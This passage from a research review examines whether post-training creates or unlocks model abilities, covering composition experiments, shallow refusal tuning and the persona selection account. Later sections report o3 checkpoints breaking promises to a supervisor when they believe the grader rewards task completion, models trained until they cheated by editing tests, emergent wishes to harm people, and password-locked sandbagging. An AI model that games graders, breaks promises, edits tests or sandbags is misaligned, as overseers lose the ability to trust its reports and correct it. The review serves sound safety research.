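The largest gain at pass@128 was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds abilities only if pre-training has left the model room to improve and the RL problems lie at its "edge of competence", where they are hard but not out of reach. They think this reconciles the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of Yuan and colleagues, because the two groups tested problems of different difficulty.

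Post-training could hardly have raised pass@128 on problems with 2–10 operations, because the base model's score was already near the maximum. The gains on 11–14 operations are also weak evidence that post-training instilled a new ability, because the base model already sometimes solved these problems within 128 tries. The gains on 15–20 operations are stronger evidence, since the base model almost never solved such problems and the most useful range of training problems did not include them.

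Even those gains could come from greater reliability at each step, as in the five-step problem of Wang and colleagues. If the success rate per operation rose from 65% to 75%, pass@128 on problems with 18 operations would rise from 5% to 52% without any new skill. Zhang and colleagues graded every step, so their data could show how much of the actual gain came from greater reliability.

Another of their experiments varied the pre-training data. The model saw problems of up to 20 operations with one kind of story, but a second kind appeared only in two-operation problems, if at all. RL then used both kinds equally, at every length. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the skill did not carry over to it after RL. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems of that kind, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

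This is good evidence that RL needs some relevant pre-training to build on, because the researchers changed only the pre-training data and kept the RL the same. The 1% threshold probably won't hold in other settings. Here, 1% of a 10-billion-token training set is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice with two-operation problems.

The researchers also split a fixed amount of compute between RL and more next-token training, both on problems with 11–14 operations. On the hardest test problems, the combination beat RL alone by 10.8 points.

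### When practice on the parts is not enough

In other experiments, models often failed to combine skills they had practised separately. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on pairs of mathematical skills and tested it on problems that need both. In one case, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. The test was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

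Training greatly improved most of the separate skills. Accuracy on a task about rotating polygons, for example, rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. Accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by a few points or not at all. There was no gain on the polynomial problems, and the two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points.

Sun and colleagues also used problems that look familiar but need a different method. In most cases, the trained model solved almost none of them. On problems about the rank of a matrix, the model's score fell from 70% before training to 40% after.

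Yuan and colleagues suggest that the OMEGA models failed to combine skills because their training never rewarded combining them. This fits Yuan and colleagues' own finding that RL on single string functions didn't help with pairs of functions. But OMEGA's problems also require more than the string problems do. A string problem specifies which function to apply next, while the polynomial problem requires the model to recognize that a method for whole numbers also works for polynomials.

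Models can sometimes learn to combine skills without practicing on combinations. In part of the DELTA study, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, with separate problems for features such as gravity or a moving container. The model then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues think code is easier to combine because a programmer can often just merge the parts. The model still solved almost none of the problems that called for a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

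*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of practice at operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another practised series of operations, each applied to the result of the one before. The second copy improved at both single operations and series, but the first improved little at series, especially those that alternated insertions and deletions.

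They explain this with a bound. If a model makes a mistake in a share ε of single operations, its chance of failing a whole series is at most

C · ε,

where C measures how poorly the single-operation practice covers the situations that arise within a series. For ten operations, C is at least 10, so an error rate of 2% guarantees only that the model fails no more than 20% of the time. If some situation in the series is five times rarer in practice than it should be, C rises to 50 and the bound guarantees nothing.

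The two copies scored about the same on single operations when insertions and deletions alternated, but small differences in accuracy compound over a series. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time would complete 30 in a row about 55% of the time, compared with 86% for a model that is right 99.5% of the time. Some of the advantage of practising series may therefore come from greater reliability on each operation rather than a separate skill of combining operations.

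### Composition that had to be taught first

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result that conflicts more directly with the string experiment. They invented an arithmetic with 11 numbers, gave the numbers new names in every problem, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions before applying RL. In half of the problems, the model must find the result of a calculation, which is easy to do by working forwards. In the other half, it is given the result and must find the starting number, which is easier to do by working backwards.

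The researchers taught different copies of the model to work forwards, backwards, or in a randomly chosen direction. All the examples had two to five steps. RL then used problems with six to nine steps, and the table gives accuracy on problems of that length.

| Method in the worked solutions | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
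| Either, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The copy that knew both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem. This is mostly unlocking, and the case is unusually clear because the researchers had taught both methods themselves. The copies that knew one method never discovered the other. The copy that worked backwards did get much better at the problems suited to its method, but only when the problems used in RL were longer than those used in fine-tuning.

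Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained several such problems together, so that the answer to one was used in the next. RL taught the model to solve chains of three to five problems when fine-tuning had included chains of two, but it brought no improvement when fine-tuning had included no chains, although the model could solve each part. They note that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions through RL alone.

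Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, some of which their model could already solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three to five. Lucky guesses are also more common in an arithmetic with only 11 numbers. A random guess is right 9% of the time, so a group of eight guesses has a 53% chance of including at least one that earns a reward. A model that can't yet follow a chain would be learning mostly from lucky guesses. A correct string is much harder to guess, so a reward in the string experiment usually meant that the model had combined the functions correctly.

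### Shortcuts that nobody taught

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) checked every step their model took. They invented a grammar in which each of 20 letters can expand into longer strings, and those strings can contract back into the letter. For example, if b can expand to dff, then dff can contract to b. They trained a small model from scratch on random sequences of these expansions and contractions. During RL, they gave it a long string and rewarded it for reducing the string to a target letter.

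The model had only 256 tokens for its solution. At the easiest of five difficulty levels, a solution that took one step at a time just fit. At higher levels such a solution was too long, so the model had to find shortcuts, which pre-training did not contain. For example, it could contract bae straight to a instead of going through bc.

With 1,024 tries per problem, the pre-trained model solved 10 of the 16 test problems at the easiest level, three at the next, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After RL, the model solved problems at all five levels within 16 tries, although RL had used problems from only the three easiest. During RL, the model first became better at single steps. Valid shortcuts started to become more common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had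 found earlier.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, which may also help to explain why it did so badly in the string experiment. It copies everything in a successful answer, including steps that break the rules but happen to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose n of G answers to a problem are correct, and a particular kind of step appears in a of the correct answers and b of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain the step gives a total proportional to

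a/n − b/(G − n).

Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a task, four of them correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the correct answers and nine of the 12 wrong ones. The shortcut's rate is 0.5 among correct answers and 0.75 among wrong ones, so GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning makes it more likely, because it trains the model to imitate the two correct answers that use it.

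Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pre-training. Models developed many shortcuts during RL only if their pre-training had often included several contractions in a row. A model pre-trained on just as many contractions, but with fewer of them in sequence, developed hardly any shortcuts. So even a complete list of the single steps a model has learned would not be enough to predict what RL can build from them. This may partly explain why two checkpoints with the same first-try accuracy responded so differently to the same training in the experiments by Mao and colleagues.

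To test the result on a larger model, the researchers had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits, again with a limit on answer length. They first fine-tuned it to use made-up names for the gates and to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted within the limit, but few of those with longer solutions, even with 1,024 tries. After GRPO, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty.

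In both experiments, the length limit created much of the difficulty. With a higher limit, the fine-tuned Qwen model might have solved many of the longer circuits one gate at a time. It gained a shorter method, which is useful and was not in its fine-tuning data, but this is different from solving a kind of problem it could not solve at any length. Qwen3-4B's pre-training data also probably included logic rules, which the model may still be able to apply when the names are made up. The grammar experiment doesn't have this second problem because its model was trained only on the grammar data.

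### Whether a new combination is a new ability

A combination of old skills can be a new ability, though one can object to all these results by denying this. If no combination counted, hardly anything would. Every computer program combines instructions from a small set, and someone can know those instructions without being able to program.

A more useful approach is to check whether success rates on the parts of a problem predict the success rate on the whole. LIMO solved one AIME geometry problem once in eight attempts, which is about the rate predicted by multiplying the success rates for its four parts, so unreliability on the parts was enough to explain the failures. In the string experiment, the same calculation predicts 73% at Level 3, but the model trained on single functions scored almost zero. That model could do the parts but did not combine them, either because it had never learned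 how or because fine-tuning had suppressed the habit.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, argue that many studies confuse combining skills in a new way with repeating a familiar procedure more often. They count the work of Yuan and colleagues among the studies that treat composition simply as applying one step after another. To separate new combinations from repetition, they trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, leaving out every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number versions.

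After RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly used the missing patterns, which it had never practised. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many samples as in training. The model seems to have learned when to use a pattern it already had. Whether RL instilled an ability therefore depends on whether the ability is defined as producing the pattern or as using it in the right place.

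The arrangement of the steps also mattered. For four-number puzzles with a division at the top level, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were correct 88% of the time when the expression divided one pair of numbers by another, and 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three. Park and colleagues think the second form is harder because the model has to write the division before it has worked out what to divide by. Two problems with the same number of steps and the same required skills can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty.

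*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that post-training may be able to teach a model a task even if the base model never produces a complete solution. It recommends looking at which component skills the model has and what stops it from combining them. This is a better guide than pass@k alone, though OMEGA and the experiments on data structures show that having the component skills doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to combine them in training.

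### From invented tasks to large models

The models in these experiments have between a few tens of millions and 14 billion parameters, and the tasks are much more uniform than ordinary training material. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between skills are less clear in real reasoning. Larger models are also trained on more text, so fewer tasks are entirely new to them, and nobody can list all the tasks in their training data.

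Some results extend to more practical tasks. He and colleagues repeated their comparison on a benchmark that requires a model to turn a user's request into calls to software functions. Practice on requests that need one call didn't prepare the model well for requests that need several, but practice on requests that need several helped with both kinds. They call this a pilot study, and it used the same 4-billion-parameter model as their main experiments.

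The sudden success in DELTA may be harder to reproduce in ordinary training, where problems of one kind are mixed with many others. If the Manufactoria puzzles made up 1% of a training set and the other problems didn't help, the jump would come after 45,000 steps instead of 450. Sun and colleagues report a speed of about 1,000 steps in three days on 16 processors, so 45,000 steps would take more than four months. A developer who stopped earlier would see no progress on these puzzles and might wrongly conclude that RL could not teach them.

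## What RLHF and safety tuning change

The invented puzzles had right answers, which made it fairly easy to see what a model had learned. RLHF and safety tuning mostly change how a model behaves, so researchers judge them by ratings and counts of harmful answers. Many have concluded from such tests that this part of post-training is shallow. That may be true of the behaviour they tested, since a base model can already be polite or refuse a request with the right prompt. The same training might look deeper on behaviour that the base model doesn't reliably show.

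### Changing only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of this training is superficial, using the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The model's inner layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, h. The output layer, a matrix W, turns h into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial if a model can gain it by changing only how it picks tokens, without changing the layers that relate tokens to one another.

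They therefore froze the base model's inner layers and added an adjustable matrix ΔW to the output layer. Training chose ΔW to minimise

Σ KL(P_chat ‖ P_new), with P_new = softmax((W + ΔW)h).

P_chat and P_new are the next-token probabilities of the chat version and the modified base model, and the sum runs over all tokens. The modified model therefore learned to imitate the chat version as closely as its output layer allowed.

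The table compares it with the plain base model, the URIAL prompt, a model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples, and the chat version. Each cell gives the result for the 7-billion-parameter model, then the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Model | GSM8K, correct | TruthfulQA, true and informative | AdvBench, harmful answers | ToxiGen, toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% / 6.6% | 34% / 23% | 66% / 80% | 0.77 / 0.85 |
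| Base with URIAL | 4.9% / 17.7% | 41% / 50% | 7% / 5% | 0 / 0 |
| LIMA fine-tuning | 5.8% / 11.4% | 42% / 51% | 84% / 82% | 0.86 / 0.91 |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% / 22.6% | 66% / 55% | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 |
| Chat version | 23.0% / 32.4% | 68% / 71% | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 |

On the two safety benchmarks, the new output layer did as well as the chat version. With both model sizes combined, it recovered 58% of the chat version's gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are factual. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge is a large part of alignment but not all of it.

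The perfect match on safety is less informative than it looks, because both models scored zero and the benchmarks had no room to show a difference. Neither benchmark's score counts refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would also score zero. The base models already gave harmless answers to 34% and 20% of the AdvBench requests. These scores depend heavily on what a model is inclined to do. LIMA's examples made the models more harmful, probably by teaching them to answer whatever the user asked.

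The lead over URIAL and LIMA on the other two benchmarks is also hard to interpret, because the new output layer was trained on roughly 3,100 questions from the same four benchmarks used for testing. The URIAL prompt and LIMA's general examples did not provide this advantage.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models token by token. The base model and the chat version differed most in about the first ten tokens of an answer. The new output layer removed nearly all of the difference there, but less of it in later tokens. In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen. The plain base model added up the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost", worked out the cost of each kind correctly, and then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The researchers attribute the error to a weaker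 ability to integrate context, but a single addition error can't show whether the model lacks that ability or uses it unreliably.

### Whether the output layer is the right place to look

An output layer can only use the hidden state h it receives. If the inner layers can do arithmetic but don't apply it to a given prompt, changing the output layer's weight update ΔW may not help, and the missing gain will count as deep knowledge under this test. The gap on GSM8K therefore doesn't show whether chat training taught the model arithmetic or made it use arithmetic it already had.

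Vergara-Browne and colleagues define superficiality by the length of the program that adapts a model, regardless of where in the network it acts. The two definitions can give opposite answers. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained count as deep by the output-layer test, because they alter the inner layers, yet they fit into 26 bytes. For the smaller Llama 2 model, ΔW has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or 131 million numbers. These could encode much more than style, but all of them count as superficial by the output-layer test.

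The output layer also does more than restyle, because each token it picks becomes part of the text that the inner layers process next. In the pastry example, a different opening was enough to make the model work step by step.

The adjustment can transfer between models. Chen and colleagues built a variant that works on the scores of the most likely tokens, so it fits any model with the same vocabulary. When they trained it on the 7-billion-parameter model and attached it to the 13-billion-parameter one, the larger model's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 80% to zero. The larger model must already have been able to write refusals, whatever the adjustment contained.

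### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning changes a network's internals in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They pre-trained small models to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. They varied the share of pre-training counting problems that were about b from 0.1% to 30%. They also added a shortcut to some of the fine-tuning data by making b appear exactly once more than a.

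When fine-tuned to count the letter b, a model that had rarely done so in pre-training learned a shortcut. It counted a and added one, so it failed on strings without the planted pattern. Removing between 5 and 15 of its neurons restored its ability to count a. Jain and colleagues call such a small change a "wrapper" around an older ability. A model that had often counted b in pre-training learned to count it properly, unless every fine-tuning example contained the shortcut.

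In one experiment, researchers compared two models that write children's stories. One had learned to write plot twists in pre-training and then to avoid them in fine-tuning. The other had never seen stories with twists. When the researchers began training both models to write twists, each produced them in 12% of its stories. After 30 steps, the first had reached 56% and the second 31%, which suggests that the first model's ability had survived fine-tuning.

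From this and other tests, Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities, but their own results limit that conclusion. They fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pre-training learning rate, which favours small changes. Even so, a model that had hardly ever counted b learned to do so when the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut sometimes failed. Fine-tuning looked like a wrapper around existing abilities mainly when the model already had abilities useful for the task. The results differed with how familiar the task was, which studies of a single familiar task could not have shown.

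### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

The best-known evidence that safety tuning is shallow comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma-7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

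A base model can therefore continue a refusal once it has been started, so safety tuning needs to supply little more than the opening. Qi and colleagues found signs of this. On harmful answers, the tuned and base models' predictions differed far more in the first few tokens than in later ones. They suggest this is because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to recover from a harmful opening. Example refusals written by people don't begin with harmful advice, and in RLHF a model that always opens with a refusal never produces harmful openings to learn from.

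Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation. If a model gives the next token of a training example the probability p, training raises that token's score with a force proportional to

1 − p.

A surprising first word with p = 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while a word the model already expects with p = 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. The base model can predict the rest of a refusal from its opening, so most of the learning happens in the opening.

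The proof assumes that p gets close to 1 after the first few tokens. In the two Llama base models that Lyu and colleagues measured, p rose sharply and then levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, the average push on later tokens was still about half the maximum, so the mechanism is plausible but may not explain all of the concentration.

If the explanation is right, how shallow the change is depends on the behaviour as well as the training method. A refusal follows a stock pattern, and its first words largely determine the rest. If the base model can't continue a behaviour by itself, it would also assign low probability to the later tokens, and training would have to change the model's predictions throughout the answer.

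Later work supports the view that safety training doesn't have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues themselves trained a model on examples that start badly and then turn into refusals, and its predictions differed from the base model's further into the response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses the conversation and makes an explicit decision. The change from training spans the whole assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades.

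A model can also recognize harm well into an answer, even though its refusals may be confined to the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn at various points in an answer and examined models' internal states at that marker. The states distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction was clearer the further the answer had gone.

A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models but does not establish that post-training affects only style. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that safety training merely makes existing refusal patterns more likely. It infers this from Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning redistributes existing reasoning abilities. Yue and colleagues studied mathematics, code and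 visual reasoning with checkable answers, so their result can't establish how a model learns to refuse, let alone how it might learn behaviour that its base model lacks.

"Shallow" describes where a change is, and even a small change can have large consequences. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how shifts in a few tokens can alter a model's overall behaviour.

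### Tests of willingness

Refusal and politeness are poor tests of whether post-training can instil a new ability. The base models rarely produced harmful answers when given a URIAL prompt or the opening words of a refusal, so they could already refuse but usually didn't without that help. A benchmark of harmful requests therefore mostly measures a model's propensity to refuse, and studies that use one were likely from the start to find that safety tuning brings out an existing ability.

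Developers also want behaviour that a base model doesn't reliably show. One example is calibrated uncertainty, where a model that says it is 70% sure is right about 70% of the time. Another is following an instruction throughout a long task. If a user tells a coding agent never to touch a certain folder, and the agent has a 99% chance of obeying at each step, it has only a 13% chance of obeying throughout a 200-step task. The same agent would score about 99% on a test with one request and one reply.

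The four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used measure neither of these, nor do the refusal experiments. TruthfulQA comes closest because it rewards true answers, but it doesn't check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On that benchmark, the new output layer recovered 94% of the gain for the smaller model and 67% for the larger one. The result is less uniform even on a task that differs only modestly from refusal.

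A gain on a 200-step task could come from a slightly stronger tendency to follow the instruction at every step, or from a new ability to keep track of the instruction as the text grows. To tell these apart, researchers could remind the base model of the instruction at each step and measure how much of the gap between it and the tuned model disappears.

### The persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, gives the most developed argument that post-training selects from what the base model already contains. To predict text written by and about people, a base model has to learn to imitate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

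The best evidence for the account is that it explains some very odd results. Fine-tuning a model to put security flaws into code in reply to ordinary requests made it express a wish to harm people. The same kind of training did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. This difference makes sense if training changes the model's character, since someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes flawed code on request is just doing as asked. If the model were only learning a coding habit, the wording of the request should make little difference to its views about people.

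Training can also change a model's behaviour without including any examples of the new behaviour. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Studies of models' internal workings suggest the same. One study of GPT-4o found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled the broad misbehaviour that followed narrow fine-tuning. This pattern also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training documents. Another found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and this direction was present in the base models too.

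Marks and colleagues acknowledge evidence that doesn't fit a strict version of the account. A small fraction of internal features, under 1% in one study, exist only after post-training, and some of these relate to refusals. They also warn that features from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would tend to miss the new ones.

In another test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that ended just before the result of a coin flip. Heads meant a task the model tends to choose, and tails meant one it tends to avoid. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically stayed near 50% for each. Since the message belongs to the user, the Assistant's character alone shouldn't affect the predicted result. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits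 may carry over into other text, but concede that post-trained models are no longer pure predictors.

The account is also hard to refute, because it attributes strange, unhuman mistakes to the limits of the underlying model, and because it is nearly always possible to describe, after the fact, a character who would have behaved as the model did. It is most convincing when it predicts a result in advance.

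The account that post-training adapts characters learned in pre-training also has a selection problem. Marks and colleagues point out that developers train assistants almost entirely on conversations, and for behaviour that a helpful and knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Such training can succeed by adapting a familiar character, so the results can't show what would happen if training demanded behaviour that no character in the pre-training data displays. The researchers expect that much more post-training could make the account less accurate, but they did not find that it predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew a lot.

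### A growing preference for the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a disposition that nobody set out to train. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what the user wants, or whatever it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) to reward. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, so to tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

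Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If each copy then wrote code with the quotation marks its grader supposedly rewarded, the copies were following the grader over the user.

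Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the grader was in conflict with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two of those three instead.

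They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

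A change like this is hard to describe as one of style or opening words, since the late checkpoint makes the promise and then breaks it. An ordinary honesty test could miss the change, because when the late checkpoint believes that the grader rewards honesty, it keeps its promise 91% of the time and looks more honest than the early one.

The evidence comes from only a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the rise was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues checked whether the trend arose because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that these explanations did not adequately account for it.

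A second experiment makes it more likely that reinforcement learning is the cause. It used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preference on one coding habit from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the effect rose from 2 to 15 points.

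These results do not show that reinforcement learning created the disposition from nothing. The earliest o3 checkpoint, which had already been through some reinforcement learning, leaned towards the grader, and the researchers did not test the base model. Pre-training text also contains plenty of students who write what the examiner wants to read, so a defender of the persona account could say that training selected and strengthened that character. The experiment does show that reinforcement learning can change what a model's honesty depends on, and the change is greater than one would expect from most claims that training's effects are shallow.

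### Behaviour absent from the base model

The rival views differ most about dispositions that a base model doesn't have. If post-training mainly selects characters, training for such a disposition should bring out the nearest available character, sometimes along with unwanted traits. Marks and colleagues suggest that an assistant trained to deny that it has moral status might learn to play a character who believes it does and lies about it. For traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off, they recommend adding characters with those traits to the pre-training data. They cite an experiment in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AI in pre-training led to a better-behaved assistant after post-training.

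If reinforcement learning can build dispositions, the reward should matter more than which characters appear in the training data. A strategy that earns reward on many kinds of task should grow stronger with more training, even if no character in the data behaves that way. The model would still have to produce the behaviour occasionally by chance, or earn partial reward for steps toward it.

The strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that a little post-training will not produce the behaviour at all. Lyu and colleagues' reasoning implies that any training that did produce it should change the whole answer, not just the first few tokens.

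One could test these predictions by filtering a disposition out of the pre-training data and giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same reinforcement learning. The persona account predicts that the filtered model will acquire the disposition late, in a distorted form, or not at all. If reinforcement learning builds dispositions itself, the two models should become more alike as training continues.

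## Models with an ability hidden or left out on purpose

Researchers can leave an ability out of a model by filtering its pre-training data, or they can train a model to have an ability and then hide it. Because they know in advance whether the model has the ability, they can check whether a method for finding abilities gets the right answer.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues made their password-locked models by fine-tuning a model on a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password, and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" It doesn't help with the problem, so the score with the password measures what the model can already do. A method for finding hidden abilities has to get the model to that score without the password.

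The main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise. Training on one field of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each field had its own password. One worked answer can't teach a model to program, so these gains must come from unlocking abilities the model already had.

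However, the examples had to suit the model. Training on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own score but often left them far below their score with the password, no matter how many examples they saw. On the bug task, a large gap remained even after training on correct reference explanations. The gap closed when the examples came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. A model can therefore train on correct answers and still not fully show an ability it has.

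The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. In one method, the model answered 640 problems per round and trained on the 64 best answers. This method recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanation, provided the locked model's visible answers were good enough to earn some reward. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at it. When the visible answers were random tokens, there were no correct answers to reinforce.

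This is close to a direct test of how the base success rate affects reinforcement learning. For a given task, the hidden ability always came from the same strong model, while the locked model's success rate without the password varied. GRPO should behave similarly. A failed reinforcement learning run is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

How much a method recovers also depends on how firmly the ability was locked. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on more of the weak model's answers slightly raised its score, even though this training contained no better answers. The effect was small compared with the gains from good examples. In a simplified task with 18-million-parameter models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning,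 though the number was still small. An ability hidden by brief fine-tuning may therefore be unusually easy to recover.

### Contests between methods

Later researchers used locked models to compare methods. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but steering the model's internal activity could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied a different steering operation to selected parts of the network. This matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so a negative result for one version of a method evidently doesn't rule out the others.

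The strength of the lock also matters. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a second kind of test model, which adds circuit breaking to the password lock. Circuit breaking trains the model's internal activity, as well as its output, to differ when the password is missing, which should make the ability harder to recover. The paper's method compares the model's activity in an honest state and a locked state. Because a real evaluator wouldn't know the password, the researchers produce the honest state without it by writing the first words of the model's answer, which partly recovers the ability.

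*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether a team of auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Training the models was an effective way to bring out their hidden abilities. But according to the paper, password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. The study used only ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

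### An ability that nobody hid

A model can also have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal even though nobody deliberately hid it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, 2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then prompted the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. To succeed, a model had to treat size and colour as separate properties.

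With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. The researchers also tried adding a direction for "blue" to the model's internal activity, and exaggerating the colour in the prompt. Each method worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

Both methods failed before step 6,000 and began to work at about the same time, so the model must have changed at that point. This suggests that the methods did not supply the blue colour themselves. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, Park and colleagues also put the finished model's prompt-processing part into earlier versions. Those versions could then draw small blue circles from about the same step at which the other two methods began to work. Later training seems to have mainly taught the model to connect the prompt to an ability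 it already had.

The pattern also appeared in photographs of celebrities. One model had to combine "female" and "with hat". Ordinary prompts never produced such images in two million training steps, but intervening in the model's internal activity did after about 500,000. An ordinary test would have classified a model with this hidden ability as unable to combine the properties, just like a model without it. If further training then made the prompts work, a before-and-after comparison would have counted this as a new ability.

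### Leaving the knowledge out

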